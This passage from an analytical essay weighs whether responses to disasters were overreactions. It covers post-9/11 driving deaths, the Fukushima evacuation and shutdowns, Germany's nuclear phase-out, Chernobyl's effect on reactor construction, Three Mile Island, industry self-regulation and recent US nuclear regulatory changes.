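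Majorities this large may exert less political pressure than they seem to, because voters who want AI slowed down can still choose a candidate over other issues, such as food prices. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Half the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last when they rated how much they cared about 13 issues. The sponsor had good reason to want AI to rank higher, which makes the result more credible.

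## Natural experiments that measure what a response cost

Polls can show that people turned against a technology after an accident, but not what their reaction cost. To measure the cost, researchers look for a natural experiment, an unplanned event that affects some people or places and not others. They compare what happened with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the response, based on earlier years, similar places or a statistical model. If that estimate is wrong by a few per cent, the estimated cost may be wrong by much more.

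Judging whether a response was an overreaction requires comparing its cost with the harm people could have expected it to prevent. Most of these studies measure that expected harm less carefully than the cost, or not at all.

### Driving instead of flying

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, although driving kills more people per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) estimated that this switch caused 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of the year, more than the 256 deaths aboard the four hijacked planes. He later extended the count to twelve months and estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths.

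These estimates depend on how many people would have died on the roads anyway. At the time, about 42,000 Americans died in traffic each year, or 10,500 every three months. A baseline that was 3% too low would therefore overstate the toll by about 315 deaths, nearly as many as Gigerenzer's first estimate. Sivak and Flannagan recalculated the toll in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, using the change in road deaths between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001. They also examined which types of road and traveller accounted for the increase, which is a useful check because people who drove instead of flying should mostly have added traffic to long-distance highways.

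*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to Gigerenzer, questions whether national totals can support his conclusion. An ecological fallacy is a mistaken inference about individuals from figures for a whole population. National totals can show that fewer people flew and more died on the roads, but not that those who died would otherwise have flown.

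*9/11, Act II* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2012) found that the increase in traffic deaths after the attacks varied widely by region, and that differences in extra driving best explained the variation. Su and colleagues, however, found a significant increase in deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not risen proportionately but citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had increased. They suggested that stress after the attacks made people drive worse. Both explanations could be partly right. Spanish driving habits did not change in the same way after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

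It is better to compare the road deaths with the deaths that people could have prevented by not flying than with all the deaths on the planes, as Gigerenzer did. If, for illustration, one passenger in ten had stayed away, a repeat of the whole attack would have killed about 26 fewer people on board. Offsetting 1,500 road deaths would have taken nearly sixty repeats within a year, or about fifteen if the true road toll was only a quarter as high. Nobody had grounds to expect that many attacks, so switching to the car was probably an overreaction even given what people could know in October 2001.

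### Japan's reactors and cold weather

After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's other nuclear plants also stopped operating. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that the reduced heating led to more deaths in very cold weather.

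The finding relies on the assumption that nothing else made cold days deadlier after the accident. But the tsunami had forced many people from their homes, and the government had asked households to save electricity. If people turned down their heating because officials asked them to, the shutdown may still have contributed to the deaths, but not through higher prices.

The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that higher electricity prices had killed more people than the accident. World Nuclear News treated this as a verdict on the policy in *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* (2019). The 2021 abstract drops the comparison and presents the result as evidence of a health benefit from nuclear power. This conclusion is sounder, because the death toll of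 one accident doesn't measure how many lives the shutdown saved.

The comparison can still show how likely another accident had to be for the shutdown to be worthwhile. In a research brief on the 2019 version, Neidell and colleagues reported no deaths directly attributable to radiation, a projected 130 radiation deaths in total, and an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. They expected deaths from higher prices, extrapolated to the whole country, to exceed the accident's toll within four years. Four years of shutdown would then have killed roughly as many people as another Fukushima. Judged on deaths alone, the shutdown was worthwhile only if a second such accident would almost certainly have happened in that time without it.

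However, a second accident could have been worse. If it would have done ten times as much harm, the shutdown needed only a 10% chance of preventing it to be justified. Japan's other reactors, about fifty of them, would have run for 200 reactor-years in four years. In the earlier illustration of how experts should update, the group with the least prior knowledge put the risk after an accident at 1 in 1,300 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of another accident in four years would be about 14%, enough to justify the shutdown. The middle group's estimate, 1 in 6,900, gives only 3%, which would make the shutdown an overreaction.

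Closing the reactors for a few months of inspections is much easier to defend than closing them for several years, because inspectors could check whether other plants had the same weaknesses. The government could have subsidised heating for people at risk, so some of the deaths may reflect how Japan paid for the shutdown as well as the decision itself.

### The Fukushima evacuation

On these figures, the evacuation killed more than nine times as many people as the radiation is likely to. This comparison isn't enough to show that the evacuation was an overreaction, because the projection of 130 radiation deaths assumes the evacuation took place and doesn't estimate how many people would have died if everyone had stayed.

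Radiation experts commonly assume that a dose of one sievert adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer, and that smaller doses add proportionally less. On that assumption, to prevent 1,232 cancer deaths, the evacuation would have had to spare the roughly 150,000 evacuees an average of about 160 millisieverts each, which is nearly seventy years of average natural background radiation. The benefit varied greatly with distance and wind, so moving people out of lightly contaminated places is much harder to justify than moving them away from the heaviest fallout.

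This calculation counts a cancer death decades later the same as the immediate death of a frail hospital patient. Counting years of life instead would make the evacuation look somewhat better, since many of those it killed were old.

In the first days after the accident, nobody knew how much radiation the damaged reactors would release, and waiting for measurements could have been disastrous. The first evacuation may therefore have been a reasonable precaution, although better planning for hospitals and care homes might have saved lives without exposing anyone to more radiation. Once officials had mapped the fallout, they could judge each town separately, yet they did not lift the evacuation orders for places such as Iitate, Tomioka and Namie until spring 2017. Keeping some people away for six years may have been an overreaction.

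### Germany's switch to coal

The same accident led Germany, on the other side of the world, to close its reactors. In 2011 it had seventeen, which provided about a quarter of its electricity. The government took eight older ones offline almost immediately, decided by May to close them for good, and closed the others in stages.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each German power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and grid limits. They compared production under the phase-out with what it would have been if the reactors had kept running. Deschenes (2022) explained in *Out of phase* that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

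Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's 2020 working paper estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out cost society about $12 billion a year, a figure that writers still quote. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, air pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of the older estimate, or about $7.9 million per death. The total therefore depends on both how many people died and how much one thinks society should spend to save a life.

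Other estimates differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions to the whole phase-out, whereas an estimate of 1,100 deaths a year would exceed that death toll in six years. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, values the extra carbon dioxide at about €74 billion. At its price of €78 a tonne, that implies roughly 950 million tonnes, about four times the other figure. Such totals depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened to coal if the reactors had stayed open. Germany could have burned less of it, but might also have exported more electricity or built fewer wind farms.

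Comparing Germany with other countries gives some idea of how long the nuclear phase-out's effect on emissions lasted. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble Germany before the phase-out. Germany's fossil-fuel emissions fell more slowly than the mix's at first, but the gap had disappeared by 2023 as renewables grew. If the phase-out caused that growth, the new renewables eventually made up for the lost nuclear power. If Germany would have built them anyway, it could have used them to replace coal sooner, and the comparison understates how much the phase-out added to emissions.

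It is also unclear how much of the cost to attribute to Fukushima. An earlier German government had already agreed to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident, then returned to a version of the old plan afterwards. Compared with the extension, this was a large change in policy. But if a later government would have reversed the extension anyway, the accident brought many of the closures forward by only a few years.

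The 2022 study concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out was worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites two estimates of how often older reactors suffer core damage, the higher of which is once in 20,000 reactor-years. If every such accident cost €500 billion, a pessimistic assumption because core damage does not always release much radiation, closing ten reactors would prevent an average of €250 million in damage a year, far less than €3 billion. Even if the true risk were four times as high, the benefit would be only €1 billion a year.

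If the accident risk were 1 in 1,300 reactor-years, the benefit would be nearly €4 billion, which is within the estimated range of costs. But Germany had run reactors since the 1960s, so its government had no reason to judge the risk as if it had hardly any evidence. Closing the reactors so early, while coal plants kept running, therefore looks like an overreaction. Only a much higher accident risk or a large benefit from avoiding nuclear waste would change that conclusion. In a 2015 survey, however, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

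### Missing reactors after Chernobyl

The largest estimate of the losses from a response concerns reactors that were never built. In a paper marked preliminary, Makarin, Qian and Wang compared how fast 34 countries added operating reactors before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The ranges below are approximate and calculated from the paper's published standard errors.

| Countries | Change in reactors added per year, per country | 95% range | Change after allowing for each country's own trend |
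|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.55 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.17 to +0.19 | −0.30 |

Makarin and colleagues estimated the number of missing reactors by multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389. They then used satellite data from 2001 to 2020 to measure how air quality changed in the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened, and calculated that each new plant saved an average of about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying that average by the 389 missing reactors gives 318 million life-years lost worldwide.

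The statistical uncertainty in the first number alone would allow for about 70 to 710 missing reactors, or roughly 55 million to 580 million life-years. Allowing for separate national trends would double the central estimate. The units also seem mismatched, because the 389 are reactors but the life-years are per plant, and many plants have several reactors. If plants averaged two reactors each, the total would fall by half.

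The counterfactual is even less certain. The calculation assumes that, without Chernobyl, countries would have kept adding reactors at the earlier rate until the 2020s. But American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors years before the accident, so much of the slowdown there had already begun. The number of operating reactors also levelled off almost immediately after Chernobyl, even though reactors take years to build. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the study, attributes this to longer construction delays in democracies, but decisions made before 1986 could have had the same effect. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) nevertheless says that Chernobyl ended nuclear construction in the United States.

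Makarin and colleagues warn that the life-years figure "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data start long after Chernobyl, and they could not measure how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented. They therefore decline to say whether the world would have been better off with more reactors.

Building fewer reactors could make the remaining ones more dangerous. After Chernobyl, the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to those elsewhere, because operators kept old plants running to meet demand. Older plants have more accidents, and the predicted risk per plant rose faster in democracies. Where the public fears reactors, replacing old ones may therefore be safer than simply refusing to build new ones.

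### Who gained from the alarm

Coal and oil companies gained from the slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl, so public fear may not have been its only cause. These companies had opposed nuclear power long before the accident. In 1970, for example, the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that strongly opposed nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues asked whether fossil-fuel interests used Chernobyl to win political support.

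One study linked campaign donations from 381 fossil-fuel companies to votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members were somewhat less likely to vote against nuclear power when they received more of this money, but after the accident they were more likely to. The change was concentrated in close votes, where a few members could decide the outcome.

Comparing each member with their own earlier record rules out the possibility that companies simply funded people who had always opposed nuclear power, but some members may have turned against it after Chernobyl and then attracted donations. The study also lacks a matching analysis of donations from the nuclear industry, which had a strong incentive to lobby for the other side.

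Fossil-fuel companies' donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle, with a statistical range from almost no increase to a near doubling. The rise came from more companies donating, not from larger donations. Oil prices also collapsed that year, which gave oil companies other reasons to want help from Congress.

Newspapers may have had a financial motive too. Those that carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising as others before Chernobyl increased their anti-nuclear coverage by about 20% more afterwards. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy significantly more advertising, so editors may have been protecting income they already had. But editors in coal and oil regions may have been writing for readers whose jobs depend on those industries.

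The British evidence is clearer on motive but weaker on policy. Miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months (0.13 a month). Members sponsored by other unions did not, and those sponsored by miners did not start speaking more about health or clean air. This suggests they were defending coal rather than voicing a general concern for safety. However, the increase began only in 1987, and parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so the speeches may have changed little.

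The earlier version of the paper also reports that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but countries with plenty of coal also have less need for reactors.

There is good evidence that public fear mattered as well. Wind and rain spread Chernobyl's fallout unevenly across Sweden, so Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, could compare areas that received different amounts. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, he found that voters in areas with heavy fallout were more likely to support the Green Party. Surveys showed that opposition to nuclear power had risen in those areas, mainly among people who followed local media closely. Lobbying is unlikely to explain this pattern, because fossil-fuel companies had no influence over where the fallout landed.

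Fear and lobbying probably reinforced each other. An alarmed public makes it safer for a politician to do what a donor wants, and an organised industry can keep lobbying after the public has lost interest. The size of a political response is therefore a poor measure of how frightened people were. It is also a poor measure of whether their fear was warranted, since a coal company can profit from a justified safety rule as easily as from an overreaction.

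## Nuclear power as a case history

Governments have restricted nuclear power because they fear that somebody will turn nuclear material or knowledge into a weapon (security) and because they fear accidents (safety). People who argue that panic crippled nuclear power usually mean panic about accidents, but they sometimes count secrecy and export bans as part of the same reaction. But the strictest security measures are older than the first nuclear power station, and no reactor accident led to them.

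### Secrecy, exports and armed guards

Nuclear technology began as a security matter and entered ordinary politics later, whereas most technologies move in the opposite direction. The US Army developed the bomb in secret during the Second World War. In October 1945 President Truman told Congress that atomic energy was too revolutionary to fit within old ideas. Scientists fought off a bill that would have given the armed forces a large share of control, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the work to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

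In other respects the Act was extraordinary. Only the government could own fissile material or the plants that produced it. Information about making bombs, producing fissile material or using it for power was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. A court could impose the death penalty on someone who passed it on intending to harm the United States. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke while senators were working on the bill, helped supporters of strict secrecy.

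Spies had already passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union when the Act became law, so it came too late to protect the American monopoly. The Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. The Act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and Britain tested its own in 1952.

President Eisenhower loosened the controls on nuclear technology while still warning of its dangers. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, he described nuclear war as a danger to civilisation and offered to share peaceful nuclear technology as part of the answer. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence. Power stations thus became a matter of ordinary politics, but weapons information was still classified from the moment it was created, as it is today. On 26 March 1979, two days before the Three Mile Island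 accident, a federal judge used that rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case in September, after similar information had appeared elsewhere.

The public may never have separated the civilian and military uses of nuclear technology as clearly as the law did. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* interprets the opposition that grew during the industry's fastest expansion as a sign that nuclear power had not fully separated from its military side.

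In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This time supplier governments made the threat claim, warning that other buyers could do the same. They began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export rules in 1978. A US law passed in 1978 required most buyers to accept international inspection of all their civil nuclear sites. Both measures stayed in place, although the suppliers exempted India in 2008.

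President Carter extended the argument to America's own industry in April 1977. He indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, in the hope that other countries would follow, but France, Britain and Japan continued reprocessing. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, yet no company has opened a commercial reprocessing plant in the United States since, mainly because fresh uranium is cheaper. The ban therefore harmed the industry less than it seemed to, and it probably achieved little because the other countries ignored it.

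After the attacks of September 2001, the threat to nuclear plants was a raid or a hijacked airliner. The Nation's *Three Mile Island* noted that the fourth plane hijacked that day had crashed only 120 miles from the Pennsylvania plant. The industry claimed that government tests had shown reactors surviving a direct hit from a Boeing 757, but the Sandia National Laboratory scientists who ran the tests disagreed. In 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, ordered plants to strengthen their guard forces and barriers. The guards are still in place, and plants still undergo regular mock attacks. The NRC later required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crashing into them.

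It is hard to judge whether these measures were worthwhile. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, but treaties and alliances also helped limit the spread, alongside export rules. Secrecy and export rules can also stop engineers from sharing safety lessons, and how much harm this has done is uncertain.

### What happened at Three Mile Island

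At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

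Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators had been trained to worry about too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency pumps that would have replaced the lost water. About half the core melted. The containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete, kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the next case could be worse, but nobody passed a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. A letter to every plant with that design would have cost almost nothing, so failing to send one was an underreaction even given what people knew at the time.

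President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. It faulted the operators, the managers and the NRC. Witnesses kept using the word "mindset", meaning a settled belief that the plants were already safe enough. Regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks and neglected the small faults that happen more often.

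The commission did not think more rules would solve the problem, and it warned against mistaking compliance with regulations for safety. It wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. It also wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but this did not happen.

The NRC still imposed new rules. It issued no new operating licences for about a year, and in 1980 it published a long action plan. Plants had to rewrite emergency procedures, improve training, review control room layouts and add instruments. The NRC also placed resident inspectors at every site and required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant.

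Many of these changes addressed what had gone wrong, and some were inexpensive. But few people had estimated what the emergency plans could end up costing. At Shoreham, on Long Island, builders finished a reactor in 1984, but the county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation because they thought one would be impossible. The plant, which had cost about $6 billion, never entered commercial service. The objection might have been correct, but it would have been far cheaper to settle it before construction began.

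### How the utilities came to police each other

A utility that runs its own reactor perfectly can still lose it if another company has an accident and the public turns against all reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, this risk gave competing firms a reason to care about each other's mistakes. According to an account published by the National Academies, an industry committee recommended a permanent body to deal with problems of plant operation, under a steering committee led by executives of Duke Power and the Salt River Project. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened that December. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* calls the accident the industry's "first significant wake-up call".

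INPO describes its methods in its section of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant, watches people work and compares the plant with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 to 5 and checks that managers correct the faults. The utilities help to write the standards, but "INPO decides", according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

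INPO cannot fine anybody or revoke a licence. Its power comes from what the other firms know and can do. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the chief executives meet in a closed session at an annual conference and see all the plants ranked from best to worst. INPO has also taken complaints to a company's board of directors. The industry's mutual insurer receives INPO's evaluation reports and can use them to decide whether a plant is insurable.

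Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), called the results a surprising success for self-regulation. American reactors became much more reliable, going from under 60% of capacity around 1980 to about 90% in the 2000s. But the NRC was also tightening its oversight, and operators were gaining experience, so no one can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO's plant reports are confidential, which encourages frankness but keeps outsiders from checking them.

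Peer pressure within the industry worked alongside the threat of government action. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. Criticism from the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), then helped to force out the company's senior managers. But neither INPO nor the NRC caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in time. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years.

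### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its emergency power supply. The operators had switched off safety systems and let the reactor fall into an unstable, low-power state. When they tried to shut it down, the control rods briefly raised the power instead of lowering it. The reactor had no containment building like the one in Pennsylvania, and a fire spread radioactive material across Europe for days. Two workers died from the explosion, and 28 more died of radiation sickness within months.

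Soviet officials had known about the flaw in the control rods for years and had not properly warned the operators. This secrecy, of a kind that governments justify on security grounds, had made an accident more likely. In the United States, the NRC decided that American reactors, which have a different design, needed no major changes. In 1989, nuclear plant operators around the world founded an international association modelled on INPO. INPO now reports that American export controls have reduced the safety information it can share with the association.

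When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down safely. The tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators, and three cores melted for lack of cooling. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but asked for further study instead of building defences. Germany responded to the accident by closing reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could survive a similar disaster, which was a much cheaper way to deal with the fault the accident had exposed.

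Before all three accidents, somebody had failed to act on a warning. Such warnings are easy to find in hindsight, and engineers raise many concerns that come to nothing. But the missing letter, the undisclosed flaw and the unbuilt sea wall all concerned the specific fault that later destroyed a reactor.

### Did overreaction end American reactor building?

*Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, claims that after Three Mile Island, delays grew and costs soared at plants under construction, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building as a result.

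The delays were severe. Pielke writes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but that by the late 1970s the same types routinely needed 150 to 200 months. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, from the same series, charts a sharp rise in costs for reactors under construction in 1979, to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. French costs rose more modestly.

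*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence about why costs rose. It uses government accounts that divide the cost of one standard reactor type into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The reactor hardware had hardly changed. The officials who kept the accounts blamed rapid growth in safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, rework and low morale.

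Productivity on building sites also fell steeply between 1979 and 1980. The amount of steel and concrete crews installed per hour declined five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally. The timing fits the claim that the response to the accident was to blame.

However, the 72% is the share due to indirect costs, not safety rules. In a survey at six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and scheduling. They attributed 27% of the lost time to missing materials and tools, a problem that had little to do with regulation.

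Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the effect of safety oversight on the cost of one structure, the containment building. Direct interference for safety, such as inspections that slowed the work, accounted for about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017. That share applies only to the containment, whose direct cost was 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The full effect of safety concerns could be larger, because four-fifths of the increase came after 1987, mostly from a new design with a much thicker steel shell, and safety was one aim of that design too.

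The American nuclear industry was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a post written with Hultman, Koomey adds that the last order came in 1978 and that utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The accident can't have caused that slump in orders, though it may have contributed to some later cancellations.

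American utilities had ordered reactors to meet growth in demand that did not occur. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, but by only about 3% from the late 1970s. Over ten years, 7% annual growth raises demand by 97% and 3% raises it by 34%, so a utility that had planned for 7% would need only about a third of its planned expansion. By 1975 American utilities had 35% more capacity than their peak demand required, about twice the usual safety margin.

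Utilities had also started building some plants with as little as 10% of the design complete, which made expensive changes likely even without new rules. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, and investors in competitive markets were less willing than captive customers to pay for overruns.

Interest rates peaked at around 20% at the start of the 1980s. High rates make a plant more expensive because the utility pays interest for years before the plant sells any electricity. If the utility borrows at a yearly rate *r* and spends evenly over *T* years, each dollar of construction spending grows, on average, to ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1) / (*T* × ln(1 + *r*)) dollars by completion. The table illustrates this with moderate rates.

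| Time to build | Cost per dollar spent, 6% interest | Cost per dollar spent, 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.16 | $1.35 |
| 12 years | $1.45 | $2.13 |

Compared with a five-year build at 6% interest, the delay alone raises the total cost by about 25% and the higher interest rate alone by about 16%, but together they raise it by 83%. About half of the increase therefore comes from the combination, and there is no correct way to attribute that half to regulators or bankers. Because interest rates were higher in 1980, a rule that a half-built plant could have absorbed in 1970 might have ruined it financially ten years later.

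Researchers who compare countries disagree about the same issue. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected cost histories for 349 reactors and found much milder increases in many countries than in the United States. It used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each plant had been built in one night. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected that overnight costs omit a major expense and that the selection of data ignored problems with the French figures. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017) answered that the critics had confused several measures, including changes in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs.

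Overnight costs are reasonable for comparing how much labour and material builders used, but they are a poor guide to whether a utility could afford a plant, especially one finished late. Even if Lovering and colleagues are right about the other countries, the comparison shows only that something in the United States was worse. Possible causes include strict regulation, custom designs and an industry split among many small utilities.

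On this evidence, overreaction to Three Mile Island did not end American reactor building, because utilities had already stopped ordering new reactors. It probably delayed many of the last plants and made them more expensive, though some of the extra money paid for overdue precautions. Koomey accepts that the accident added cost and delay, and that regulators may have gone too far in some cases.

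The early collapse in orders is evidence against blaming the accident, but it does not rule out that excessive regulation contributed. Safety rules were multiplying before 1979, and they may have been excessive even without an accident to trigger them. The early collapse also does not rule out that memories of Shoreham deterred utilities from building when demand recovered, although cheap gas gave them another reason not to build.

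### Do safety rules ever go away?

The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of regulators to add safety rules after incidents and seldom remove them. Nuclear power seems an obvious example, with new requirements after Three Mile Island, the September 11 attacks and Fukushima. If the ratchet exists, rules that were sensible precautions when nobody understood a danger will stay in force after the uncertainty that justified them is gone.

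Safety rules can still go unenforced. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made, some of which the NRC had declared "resolved" as far back as 1978. One concerned the drains that recycle emergency cooling water, where a blockage could lead to a meltdown. POGO was campaigning for tighter regulation, but the backlog is hard to reconcile with the view that the NRC only ever tightens regulation.

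The NRC has also removed some rules. In 2003 it dropped a requirement for equipment that slowly removes hydrogen after an accident, having decided that the equipment did little against the most serious accidents. Since the 1980s, the NRC has had to show that most new demands on existing plants add enough safety to justify their cost. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a Republican Congress turning against nuclear regulation in the 1990s. The ratchet is better understood as a tendency that political pressure can overcome than as inevitable.

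That pressure is now much stronger. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 encouraged new reactor designs with prizes and lower licensing fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the NRC completed a framework, ordered by an earlier law, that lets designers show how a reactor meets safety goals instead of following rules written for conventional water-cooled plants.

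President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further, giving the NRC 18 months to rewrite all its regulations and setting the same limit for decisions on new reactors. According to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), the order also told the agency to drop the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose even at tiny doses. The order's preamble contrasts 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with only two new ones that have entered commercial operation since. Utilities already had more capacity than they needed by 1978, the year of the last reactor order, but the comparison makes the NRC look responsible for the collapse.

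The NRC has been carrying out the order. In October 2026 it let companies reuse safety data from military and Department of Energy reactors, and in November it published deadlines for contested licence hearings. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped a proposal to limit who could represent the public at these hearings without a lawyer. Another November rule narrows the work of the NRC's independent committee of safety experts, which would no longer have to review licence renewals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported that the rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

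The NRC expects that last change to save about $390,000 a year. If a severe accident would cost $500 billion, the saving is worthwhile only if the narrower reviews raise the yearly chance of such an accident by less than about 1 in 1.3 million. Nobody can measure a risk that small, so the case for the change rests on the value of quicker decisions rather than the money saved.

Speed also depends on staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported that unusually many staff had left the NRC and that the White House had proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the most experienced people had left. An agency that has to rewrite its rules and judge unfamiliar designs with fewer experts could underreact to the next warning.

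Some closed reactors are returning to service. The NRC has approved a restart at Palisades in Michigan, the first for an American reactor that was being dismantled. At Three Mile Island, the undamaged Unit 1 reopened in 1985, six years after the accident, and closed in 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand among the causes of such closures. In 2025, Unit 1's owner was aiming to reopen it in 2028. Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and by then Japan had restarted fourteen of the reactors it shut after Fukushima. Germany has not reversed its phase-out.

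These reversals do not prove that the original restrictions were overreactions, because a reactor's profitability can change without any change in its safety. Unit 1 closed because it was losing money, and its owner wants to restart it because electricity is now worth more.

National security, which in 1946 was the reason for keeping private companies away from reactors, is now a reason for letting some be built without the civilian regulator's approval. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported that another of the May 2025 orders opened the way for the Departments of Energy and Defense to authorise reactors on federal land for national security purposes, to power military sites and AI data centres. The NRC would have no direct role. Opponents of the October data rule worried that classified test results from such projects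 could keep outsiders from checking whether the reactors were safe.

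## Two expert warnings: the Year 2000 problem and the population forecasts

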